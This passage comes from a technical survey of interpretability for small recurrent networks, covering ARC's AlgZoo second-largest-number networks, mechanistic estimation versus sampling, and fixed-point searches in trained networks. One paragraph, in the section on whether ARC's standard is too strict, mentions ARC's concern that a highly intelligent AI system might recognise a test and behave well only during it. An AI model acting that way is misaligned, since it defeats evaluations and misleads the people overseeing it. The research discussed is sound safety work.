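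Their method trains a network with ten ReLUs, more than it needs, and then simplifies it. They record the regions that the trained network visits and its moves between them. Then they consider replacing one ReLU with a plain linear unit, which removes a border and merges the regions on either side. They allow the replacement unless it would put two fixed points in one region. Trying all the permitted sequences of replacements gives a tree of simpler candidates, and for ten ReLUs the search takes about 0.2 seconds. Each candidate starts with the large network's weights and is trained further, with the large network as its teacher. During this training, the chosen ReLUs gradually become linear over 200 rounds.

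They tested this on four chaotic systems and two memory tasks. Three of the systems are versions of Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit whose state swirls around several centres, or scrolls. The fourth is a set of equations called the Dadras system. In the memory tasks, the network has to hold two or three bits, and a pulse can change each bit. The table shows how often each approach produced a network with the minimal structure across 30 random starts.

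| Task | Direct training with few ReLUs | Large network, then reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 0% | 15% |
| Memory, 2 bits | 48% | 92% |
| Memory, 3 bits | 29% | 78% |

The improvement is large on most of the tasks. Candidates from the tree succeeded much more often than random choices that left the same number of ReLUs, so it matters which ReLUs are removed. The smallest networks for the Chua systems had 5, 7 and 9 regions, exactly one per fixed point. The Dadras network needed six regions for its five fixed points, so it did not attain the bound.

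A reduced network can have the right number of regions but have fixed points in the wrong places. Tamura and Tanaka found that 99%, 96% and 81% of the fixed points in the reduced Chua networks, for 3, 4 and 5 scrolls respectively, were close to those of the original system, compared with only 22% in the reduced Dadras networks. The large Dadras networks had already missed some fixed points, and reduction preserves the large network's structure, including its errors. The small memory networks stored all the bit patterns in the right places, but they generally made more errors than the large ones they came from.

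The extra training changes the candidate's weights and can also change the routes it takes between regions, as it did in some of the Chua cases. The method is therefore a good way to get a network that does the same job and is simple enough to read, but it gives much weaker evidence about how the large network did that job.

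## Three networks that find the second-largest number in a list

Researchers can try to understand a trained network without simplifying it by choosing a very small one. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of such networks. It contains recurrent networks and transformers (the architecture behind most large language models) with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and ARC trained each one on a simple algorithmic task. The largest one ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied in depth has 432, and ARC has so far failed to explain it.

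### The task and the networks

Both of these networks, and a smaller one with ten parameters, take in a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest. For the list 0.3, −1.1, 0.9, the correct output is the first position. All three use the simple update from the first section, with ReLU as the function f. After the last number, the readout V turns the hidden state into one score per position, and the network outputs the position with the highest score. With d units and lists of n numbers, U has d input weights, W has d² recurrent weights and V has nd readout weights.

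| Units | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 33% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 10% |

These accuracies are for lists of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training minimised a loss that depends on how far the right position's score exceeds the others. This loss is closely related to accuracy, and ARC ignores the difference.

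One run of the largest network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so a laptop can measure its accuracy on a million lists in seconds. ARC wants to know whether someone can deduce the same figure from the weights.

### Two tests of an explanation

ARC regards an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy. It has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a rough argument from its weights puts its average output at 0, and a hundred tested inputs all produce an output of 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because the argument so far gives no reason to expect the untested inputs to resemble the tested ones. It could estimate 1 only if it had such a reason.

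ARC usually tests an estimate by comparing its squared error with that of random sampling given the same compute. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, testing it on 100 random lists gives an accuracy estimate that is typically off by 2.1 percentage points. With 10,000 lists, the typical error falls to 0.21 points, but this takes about 29 million multiplications. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate that uses 29 million multiplications therefore also has to come within about 0.21 points. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or, better but with more compute, by training again from different random starts.

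ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling in this sense, for any architecture and any weights, if it receives a suitable explanation of the network as advice. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights. To prevent the advice from simply stating the accuracy, ARC requires the estimator to answer many related questions about the network and averages its error over a random choice of question. Another version of the conjecture also requires that an algorithm that monitors the training run can produce the explanation in about the time that training takes.

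No one has proved any of this. ARC's intuition is that if a network's accuracy differs from a naive estimate by more than chance would allow, some structure in the weights must be responsible, and an explanation can describe it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses chess to show how broad the conjecture is. If the conjecture is right, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

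ARC's other test is surprise accounting, which counts coincidences in bits. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ carries k bits of surprise. The total includes the surprise from any check the explanation relies on that could easily have come out differently, plus whatever remains unexpected about the network's accuracy after the explanation. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. A list of thousands of separately checked cases fails, even if every entry is correct, because each check adds to the total. ARC generally considers this test harder to pass than matching sampling.

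### Ten parameters

The analysis of the smallest network starts by removing a freedom in the weights that makes no difference. If we multiply all the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number, its value grows by the same factor, and dividing all the weights out of it by that number cancels the change. ARC used this to make the input weights exactly 1 and −1. The signs and sizes of the remaining weights then fall into a simple pattern:

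h₁ ← max(0, x − p h₁ + q h₂)

h₂ ← max(0, −x + r h₁ − s h₂)

Here p and s lie between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's. The readout weights give Δ = v h₂ − u h₁, where u and v are positive. The network outputs "second position" when Δ is positive, which is correct if x₀ is greater than x₁.

Suppose the first number, x₀, is positive. After the network reads it, the units hold x₀ and 0. After the second number, they hold max(0, x₁ − p x₀) and max(0, r x₀ − x₁), which leaves three possibilities.

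| Second number | Units that are on | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Below p x₀ | h₂ | v (r x₀ − x₁) |
| Between p x₀ and r x₀ | Both | (up + vr) x₀ − (u + v) x₁ |
| Above r x₀ | h₁ | −u (x₁ − p x₀) |

If x₁ is below p x₀, it is the smaller number, and Δ is correctly positive. If x₁ is above r x₀, it is the larger number, and Δ is correctly negative. Both results follow from the signs and sizes alone. Mistakes are possible only in a wedge around the line x₀ = x₁, where both units are on. Δ has the right sign throughout this wedge only if its two coefficients, up + vr and u + v, are equal. A negative x₀ gives three more pieces and another wedge, where uq + vs must equal u + v. ARC found that the coefficients agree to about one part in 2¹¹ in both wedges.

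This gives the error rate. Because x₀ and x₁ are independent and normal, the point (x₀, x₁) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The network is wrong when that direction falls in one of the two wedges between the line x₀ = x₁ and the line where Δ is zero. The lines have slopes of 1 and 1 + 1/2,048, so each wedge spans about 1/4,096 of a radian. Together the wedges cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 12,900, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to reach the same precision. Using the exact coefficients would improve the estimate with almost no extra computation.

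ARC's surprise account for this argument has three entries:

| Check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights in W is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient of Δ is larger, in each of the 4 pieces with one unit on | 4 bits |
| Two near-equalities, each to one part in 2¹¹ | 22 bits |

The rescaling and the algebra add no bits because they would be the same for any weights, and almost no surprise remains in the accuracy itself. The total is about 40 bits, though 36 might be enough, because the four comparisons in the middle row follow from the sizes of p, q, r and s. ARC argues that training plausibly needed about this much optimisation, since random weights would rarely give such nearly equal coefficients. This estimate is much less precise, because nobody has counted the bits of optimisation. The only firm upper limit is the storage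 for the weights, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits per weight.

The analysis also shows how to improve the network. Setting p, q, r, s, u and v to exactly 1 removes both wedges and gives the perfect hand-written network described earlier. On the list (1, 2), its units hold 1 and 0 after the first number. After the second, they hold max(0, 2 − 1) = 1 and max(0, −2 + 1) = 0. The scores are 1 and −1, so the answer is the first position, which holds the 1. On (2, 1), the units hold 2 and 0, then max(0, 1 − 2) = 0 and max(0, −1 + 2) = 1. The scores are −1 and 1, so the answer is the second position, which again holds the 1.

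### Thirty-two parameters

The network with two units and two numbers had six linear pieces. With four units and three numbers, there are at most 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 on/off patterns, many of which can't occur. A computer could easily check them all, but ARC would not consider that an adequate explanation, because each pattern would add to the total surprise. ARC looked for approximate symmetries instead.

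Symmetry makes the hand-written network easier to analyse. If both inputs change sign, its two units exchange values and Δ changes sign, so an analysis of the lists that begin with a positive number also covers those that begin with a negative one. The three-number task has a similar symmetry, because the second-largest of three numbers is the middle one, and it stays in the middle if all three change sign. A network whose units exchanged values in a suitable way would give the same answer for a list and its sign-flipped copy, and half the cases would be redundant.

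Some weights that would be equal in a perfectly symmetric network are only nearly equal in a trained one. Treating them as equal saves computation and replaces many separate checks with a few, but makes the estimate less accurate. ARC produced two estimates for the 32-parameter network, using different sets of symmetries and different amounts of computation. It judged their efficiency by adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error, and found that they roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than for the smaller one. As before, the analysis led to a better network, which has hand-written weights and is right 99.99% of the time, up from 98.5%.

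So the advantage over sampling, which was enormous with ten parameters, had already disappeared with 32.

### Five of the sixteen units

Going through the cases is out of the question for the 432-parameter network, since sixteen units and ten numbers allow up to 2¹⁴⁵ on/off patterns. ARC turned to asking what individual units compute. It found five units, which it numbers 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, that receive almost nothing from the other eleven. After rescaling, the weights into them are all close to 1, −1 or 0. With the weights rounded to those values, units 2 and 4 follow

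unit 2 ← max(0, unit 2 + unit 4)

unit 4 ← max(0, x − unit 2 − unit 4)

where x is the number that the network is reading. Let R be the largest number so far, or zero if they have all been negative. Units 2 and 4 always add up to R. This is true at the start, when everything is zero. If it is true before the network reads x, then unit 2 becomes R, and unit 4 becomes max(0, x − R), the amount by which x exceeds the old maximum. The new sum is the larger of R and x, which is the new maximum, so it remains true after every step. Unit 2 therefore holds the maximum without the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount that the latest number added.

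The other three units build on this pair:

unit 6 ← max(0, unit 2 − x)

unit 7 ← max(0, unit 2 + unit 4 − x)

unit 1 ← max(0, unit 2 + unit 4 + unit 6 − unit 7 − x)

In general, max(0, a − b) equals the larger of a and b, minus b. Unit 7 therefore holds the current maximum minus the latest number. Unit 6 gets its maximum from unit 2 alone, which does not yet include the previous number. It holds the maximum of everything except the previous number, again minus the latest one. In unit 1, the difference between units 6 and 7 corrects the running maximum so that it leaves out the number two places before the latest. ARC calls such quantities leave-one-out maxima. This is what happens on a short list:

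| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Adding the latest number, 0.7, back to unit 7 gives 2.0, the maximum. Adding it to unit 1 gives 1.2, the second-largest number, because unit 1 leaves out the 2.0 at this step. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and then the new maximum is the second-largest. A full set of leave-one-out maxima therefore gives the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, if at least two numbers are positive. (Fewer than two are positive in 11 of every 1,024 lists of ten, or about 1%.) ARC extended the idea into a hand-written network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 units and gets 99% of lists right.

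### Where the analysis stops

The hand-written network is more accurate than the trained one, but it doesn't explain how the trained one works. It has 22 units, while the trained network has 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained units with counterparts in it. Most of the remaining eleven units receive substantial input from many others, so no small group can be separated out and solved.

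Rounding the weights is also a problem. Suppose the weights carrying the maximum forward were 0.98 instead of 1. A maximum from nine steps earlier would then have shrunk by about 17%, which could easily put it below the second-largest number. Units such as unit 1 are also affected by errors in the units that feed them. ARC did not track these errors, which grow as the units become more complicated. The rounded formulas describe units that work perfectly, but the trained network gets about one list in 21 wrong, so an accuracy estimate has to account for the errors that rounding leaves out.

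ARC therefore has no estimate for this network that competes with sampling. It expects that such an estimate would have to combine this kind of unit-by-unit analysis with the case-checking that worked on the smaller networks, mostly by algorithm rather than by hand. ARC published the problem as an open challenge and said it would consider a solution for most of the larger AlgZoo networks, including this one, a major research breakthrough. A good method should also work on five other networks of the same shape that ARC trained from different random starts.

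One reader of the announcement found that the total input units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden state is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with a negative second-largest counted as zero. The weights depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. This sum accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though closer to 95% in some subsets of the data. ARC's formulas for units 1, 6 and 7 have the same form, with the weight switching from the largest number to the second-largest when the largest is the one left out. The fit therefore supports ARC's analysis and extends it to unit 8. It does not show how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position, and the reader had not yet examined ten of the units.

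Another reader, Martin Keane, replaced every number except the two largest with zero, and the network then got every list right. He found that the hidden state moves along a spiral after the two numbers arrive, and that the readout turns the angle along the spiral into a position. A shift about a quarter as large distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from those where the second-largest does. Disabling almost any unit badly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the eleven unexplained units are important.

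Jacob Hilton, who wrote ARC's announcement, asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy. Hilton thought Keane was getting close, but said he would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane then worked out which units are on at each step after the large numbers arrive. This sequence was quite stable for given positions of the two numbers. Once it is fixed, the remaining steps are all linear and multiply together into a single matrix, as in the region-by-region solutions of the previous section. Each pair of positions has its own matrix, making 90 in all. The size of the largest eigenvalue is between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it comes second, so the network handles the two orders quite differently.

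This is probably the most complete account of the network so far, but it covers only lists with eight zeros, on which the network makes no mistakes. The network errs only when the other eight numbers are present, so estimating its accuracy would require working out how those numbers disturb the spiral or change which units are on. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution to the challenge.

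### Formulas and sampling in random networks

ARC's main strategy is to start with networks with random weights, and later work out how to update its estimates at each step of training. It has concentrated on feedforward networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs), which pass an input through a series of layers with different weights. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate means, variances and higher-order statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC expects random recurrent networks to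 be much harder because they reuse the same weights at every step, which makes interesting structure more likely to arise by chance. ARC connects this with their ability to imitate any computer program.

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants receive the weights of random feedforward networks and must estimate their average outputs within a computing budget. They may use any method, although ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 units, and formulas alone did badly at that depth. According to a participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, a formula that tracks only means and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The gain from the organisers' own third-order formula shrank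 from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The strongest published entries ran the network on carefully spaced inputs, and some used formulas to correct the results. Team Puffi's entry, described in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, used 66,048 such inputs and corrected the final answer with formulas for the first nine layers. The correction reduced the squared error by 17.6%. In mid-August the top-ranked entry's method was still unpublished, and the organisers had not yet announced results on fresh networks. The second phase uses wider, shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, which should favour formulas. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combines a formula, weighted at 75%, with sampling, weighted at 25%.

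The networks in this contest are untrained, so even if a method based on formulas eventually wins, that would not show that such methods work on trained networks. AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### Whether the standard is too strict

One could reasonably object that ARC is asking for too much. The work on the 432-parameter network was quite successful by ordinary standards, because it identified to a good approximation what five units compute and led to a more accurate network. Under ARC's tests, none of this counts until it produces a number. That number is then judged against the accuracy measured by running the network, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second and is the better method for anyone who only wants to know the accuracy.

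ARC looks for alternatives to sampling mainly because it ultimately cares about quantities that sampling can't measure. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, which ARC calculates would take about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate by sampling. Someone who understood that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs. ARC also worries that a highly intelligent system might recognise a test and behave well only during it, in which case even a huge number of test runs might not be reliable. The second-largest task is practice for such problems and has the advantage that sampling finds the right answer with little computation.

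The standard also makes failure easier to detect. ARC says it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its estimation methods were good enough, and now it can check them by experiment or proof. In this case, without the requirement to produce an accuracy figure, it would be easy to mistake the five solved units and the 99%-accurate hand-written network for an explanation of the trained network.

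ARC also argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex networks and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should first be able to understand these networks. This argument is persuasive for people who want complete understanding, but it gives those who only want to find a specific fault in a specific model little reason to change their approach, since a partial analysis may be enough.

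ARC does not require a human to understand the explanation. It expects that explanations of large networks may be as big and as incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and that an algorithm would use them to produce the estimate. ARC therefore calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". A method could pass ARC's test on the 432-parameter network without giving anyone a procedure they could follow. Keane's spiral does not pass the test, although a person can picture it.

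## A network that stores three bits, and the search for its fixed points

A network of 1,000 tanh units has no linear regions to solve one at a time and is far too large to analyse unit by unit, but we can still look for the points where its hidden state comes to rest. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak showed how to find these points with a numerical search, and how much of a trained network's behaviour they can explain. Researchers were still using this search, with small changes, in 2026.

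### Turning saddles into minima

Stable fixed points are easy to find by running the equations forwards, because a run that settles down ends at one. Running the equations backwards finds the fixed points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, because some small displacement from a saddle grows whether time runs forwards or backwards. But saddles usually lie on the borders between basins, so we need to find them to understand how a network switches between two states.

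Sussillo and Barak's networks run in continuous time. Write x for the state and F(x) for its velocity, so that a fixed point is a state where F(x) = 0. Their search uses the function

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

where |F(x)| is the speed. (For a network that updates in steps, F is the next state minus the current one.) q is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. A computer can start from any state and keep adjusting it so that q falls. This is no longer a run of the network, and since q depends only on the speed, it makes no difference whether the motion near a fixed point leads towards it or away from it.

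Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with two variables:

x₁′ = (1 − x₁²) x₂

x₂′ = x₁/2 − x₂

The second velocity is zero when x₂ = x₁/2. The first velocity is then (1 − x₁²) x₁/2, which is zero when x₁ is 0, 1 or −1. The fixed points are therefore (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian has the rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (½, −1). At the origin its eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0, so they are about 0.37 and −1.37. In continuous time a positive eigenvalue means growth, so the origin is a saddle. At the other two fixed points both eigenvalues are −1, so both points are stable.

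From (0.2, 0.1), where the velocity is (0.096, 0), the system moves away from the origin and ends at (1, ½). Minimising q from the same state leads to the origin instead. Close to the origin, q is approximately ½[x₂² + (x₁/2 − x₂)²], a sum of squares that increases in every direction from there, including the one in which the system moves away. The saddle is therefore a local minimum of q. The other two fixed points are also local minima, so the search has to start from many different states to find all three.

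### When a slow point is good enough

The search can also end at a state where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak call such a local minimum a ghost, and give this example:

x₁′ = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

If a is negative, there are two fixed points. They merge at a = 0 and disappear when a is positive, but q still has a minimum at (½, ½ + a/2). The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0 and −2 (the paper mistakenly gives the second as −√2), so nearby states move quickly onto a common path and then drift slowly along it. For small a, a run needs roughly 2π/√a units of time to get past this ghost of the fixed points, or about 63 for a = 0.01. On a task that takes 5 units of time, the ghost would act much like a real fixed point.

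Linearisation around a slow point is useful when the linear part of the motion is larger than both the constant drift and the nonlinear terms. Suppose the velocity at a displacement δ from a slow point is 0.001 − 0.5δ + δ². The linear part is larger than the drift when δ is above 0.002, and larger than the squared term when δ is below 0.5, so linearisation works between these two limits. At a true fixed point the drift is zero, so there is no lower limit.

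Sussillo and Barak tested this on their network that averages the last two pulses, the one with a sheet of slow points. They replaced it with a patchwork of 2,000 linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points, and let the state follow the system of whichever slow point was nearest. After each new pulse, the network has to store the new value and move the previous one into the older slot. They ran the real network during the one-second pulse and the patchwork for the next 20 seconds. The patchwork stored the new value with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and moved the older one with an error of 0.074. For pulses between −1 and 1, those are typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, whereas the original network's mean squared error on its task was around 10⁻⁷. The linear pieces reproduce the mechanism, but they lose a lot of precision, especially in the second operation. (A later approach replaces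 the scattered slow points with a single smooth curve, called a slow manifold.)

### The procedure

The full analysis has six steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task, record the states it passes through, and pick several hundred of them at random.
2. Hold the input constant, often at zero, and minimise q from each of these states.
3. Keep the results with q below a chosen threshold, and merge any that are the same point up to rounding.
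4. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and count the eigenvalues that mean growth.
5. Start runs a tiny distance from each saddle, along its unstable directions, and see where they end.
6. Vary the inputs, and check that the state moves as the map of fixed points predicts.

The first step matters because most states in a 1,000-dimensional space are far from any the network visits. Starting from real trajectories concentrates the search on fixed points that could affect how the network performs the task.

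In 2018, Matthew Golub and David Sussillo published FixedPointFinder, a toolbox that other researchers can use to run the search. *JEDI* (2026), a method for inferring neural dynamics, uses a modified version of the toolbox.

### Three bits in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a network with three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally sends a short pulse of +1 or −1 and is otherwise zero. The matching output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse until the next one, while ignoring the other two inputs. The network therefore has to remember one of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs at any time.

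The network had 1,000 tanh units with random connections between them. Training changed only the readout's 3,000 weights. This was enough to change the network's behaviour because the outputs fed back into the units. The training procedure did not specify where the network should store its memories, or that they should be fixed points.

The search started from 600 states, taken from runs that covered all the transitions between memories, and found 26 distinct fixed points. For comparison, the bits could be stored in three separate units like the one from the first section, h(t+1) = tanh(1.5 h(t)). Each unit has two stable fixed points and an unstable one at zero, so the three together have 3³ = 27. These form a cube with points at the corners, at the middle of each edge and face, and at the centre.

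| Unstable directions | Three separate units | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 (corners) | 8 |
| 1 | 12 (edges) | 16 |
| 2 | 6 (faces) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 (centre) | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 26 |

The totals are almost the same, but the arrangement is quite different. The 8 stable points are the memories. Each of the 16 saddles has one unstable direction and 999 stable ones, so the states that converge to it form a 999-dimensional surface, which has enough dimensions to separate two basins. A pulse that changes a stored bit must push the state across one of these surfaces.

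To test this, Sussillo and Barak took the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and varied the strength of the pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse got stronger, the state came closer to the saddle before falling back to the old memory. Beyond a certain strength, it went on to the new one. This is good evidence that the saddle controls the switch, much stronger than just finding a saddle between two memories. However, they showed this for only one of the 24 transitions that flip a single bit.

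A cube has 12 edges, so if every saddle lies between two neighbouring memories, 16 saddles are more than the task requires. Sussillo and Barak found pairs of memories with more than one saddle between them, and note that these redundant saddles do not appear in networks designed to store 8 patterns. The two points with four unstable directions seem to connect three memories each and have, in their words, "no obvious utility". Extra fixed points that don't affect the outputs do not increase the training loss.

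Other researchers have found the same eight memories with different saddles around them. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports eight stable points and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions, which is closer to the cube. *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* (2020) describes networks trained by gradient descent whose memories also form a cube, but its orientation differs from network to network. Some trained three-bit networks have no fixed points, so the map describes a particular network rather than every network trained on the task.

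In a tanh network, it is hard to tell whether the missing points of the cube are absent or the search overlooked them. Tamura and Tanaka trained piecewise-linear networks on the same task and solved for their fixed points exactly, region by region. Their ten-ReLU networks had a stable point near every corner of the cube, but only about 28% of the other 19 positions had a fixed point of the right type nearby. So trained networks do leave out or misplace much of the ideal structure, even when the memories are in the right places.

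### Predicting an oscillation from its centre

The three-bit network is a favourable case because it spends most of its time close to fixed points. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave whose frequency depends on a constant input. The state of this network travels around a loop and never comes to rest. They used 51 values of the input, with target frequencies from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time, so one cycle lasts between about 10 and 63 units of time.

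They ran the search separately for each input, holding the input at its actual value. Each time, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop, with two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. For the four slowest waves, they also found a second fixed point outside the loop. The two unstable eigenvalues are a complex pair, α ± iω. In the linear approximation, a displacement in the unstable plane rotates at ω radians per unit of time and grows as e^(αt). The values of ω closely matched the target frequencies for all 51 inputs.

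This is surprising, because the loop is far from the fixed point and linearisation is only guaranteed to work nearby. They therefore measured the terms of the expansion along each loop, and the linear term was always at least twice as large as the quadratic one. The linear analysis explains the wave's frequency but not its amplitude. In a linear system with positive α, the spiral would keep growing forever, so the nonlinear terms must hold the amplitude at 1.

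One can't count on this in general. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023) calculated in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* that, for a standard model of a chaotic random network, the fixed points and the network's motion occupy separate shells of the state space. Such a network is therefore normally far from its fixed points, and one has to check each time whether they still help to explain its motion.

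### Fixed points that the search misses

Running 6,000 searches instead of 600 might find more than 26 fixed points. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, write that they know of no method that efficiently locates every fixed point of an arbitrary network. Their own method follows the states at which the velocity is parallel to a chosen direction, whether it points forwards or backwards. These states normally form a curve, called a directional fibre. Every fixed point lies on it, because a velocity of zero counts as parallel to any direction.

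If the chosen direction in the first two-variable example is (1, 0), the velocity is parallel to it wherever x₂′ = 0, which is the line x₂ = x₁/2. This line passes through all three fixed points, (−1, −½), (0, 0) and (1, ½), so following it finds them all, including the saddle.

Finding every fixed point is harder in larger networks. On one network of 64 units, Katz and Reggia followed the fibre to 694 fixed points that a search from many starting states had missed, but that search found 476 that they had not reached along the fibre. Those 476 must lie on parts of the fibre that the computer never reached, such as pieces not connected to the part it followed. Neither list was close to complete, and nobody knows how many points both methods missed.

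An exact count is possible for some special architectures. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) gives a method that finds every fixed point of a piecewise-linear network with low-rank connections. It can do this because the network's state can reach only some of the linear regions. In the paper's example, which has 17 fixed points, the SCYFI algorithm generally missed some when allowed the same number of matrix inversions. But the exact method also requires too much computation if the rank is high enough.

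An incomplete list of fixed points matters more for some conclusions than for others. The pulse test supports the role of one saddle whether or not others exist. The claim that the network has no other stable state is much riskier, because an unusual input could leave the network stuck in one that the search missed.

### How slow is slow?

Katz and Reggia derive a threshold for exact fixed points by calculating how large a velocity rounding errors alone could produce, and they reject any point that moves faster. For slow points, researchers choose the threshold themselves. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts points with q below 10⁻¹⁰, and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) accepts those below 10⁻⁸. *JEDI* uses 10⁻¹⁵ for a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. Sussillo and Barak went as high as 10⁻⁴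 to show the whole sheet of slow points in the averaging network, but used 10⁻¹⁰ for the linear patchwork. A stricter threshold would have made each linear system more accurate but left more of the sheet uncovered.

These numbers are hard to compare, since q depends on the number of units, their scale and the length of a time step. A q of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a speed of √(2q), or about 0.00014 per step, which would move the state 0.14 in 1,000 steps. That speed may be negligible for a ten-step task but ruinous for a memory that has to last 1,000 steps. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses a relative standard, requiring the speed to be orders of magnitude below that of the network's normal activity. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) returns to the original reason for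 looking at slow points and requires the drift to be significantly smaller than the linear term. This criterion is better, but it depends on how far from the point the network operates, so it doesn't give one number for all networks.

### Finding the borders as well

The list of fixed points shows where the memories are, and the saddles give isolated points on the borders between their basins. The rest of each border is still unknown, and a pulse can push the state across it far from any saddle. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, look for a function ψ that is zero on the border, just as q is zero at fixed points. They require ψ to grow exponentially along every run:

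ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0)) e^(λt), with λ > 0

A state on the border never reaches a stable state. If it converges to a saddle, ψ must stay finite, and since ψ grows exponentially from any nonzero value, it must start at zero.

For the equation x′ = x − x³, which has stable points at ±1 and an unstable one at 0, they derive ψ = x/√|1 − x²| with λ = 1. An exact ψ like this can give a closed-form solution to a nonlinear system. For example, if x starts at 0.1, ψ starts at 0.1005. After 2 units of time, ψ is e² times as large, or 0.743, and solving for x gives 0.596 without computing any intermediate steps.

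Nobody has such a formula for a trained network of any size, so Dabholkar and Barak train a second neural network to approximate ψ. The equation alone is not enough to train it, because ψ = 0 everywhere is also a solution, and so is a ψ that is zero throughout one basin. To test the method on a 64-unit network that stores one bit, they drew curves from one memory to the other and ran the network from 100 points on each curve to see where the outcome flipped. The predicted crossings agreed closely with the results. They could also use ψ to design a push that switches the memory but is smaller than one aimed straight at the other memory. The method also works when the border contains no fixed points for minimising q to find, as when an unstable cycle separates two stable cycles.

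This is probably the most useful recent addition to the search, but its accuracy is not guaranteed. It uses one trained network to approximate a property of another, whereas Eisenmann and colleagues construct borders for piecewise-linear networks starting from exact equations.

### Fixed points that move with the input

Each fixed point is defined for one value of the input. In the three-bit task the input is zero except during brief pulses, so one set of fixed points applies for almost the whole trial. In the sine-wave task the input never changes. Noise can also move the fixed points, and *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) modifies the function being minimised to account for this shift.

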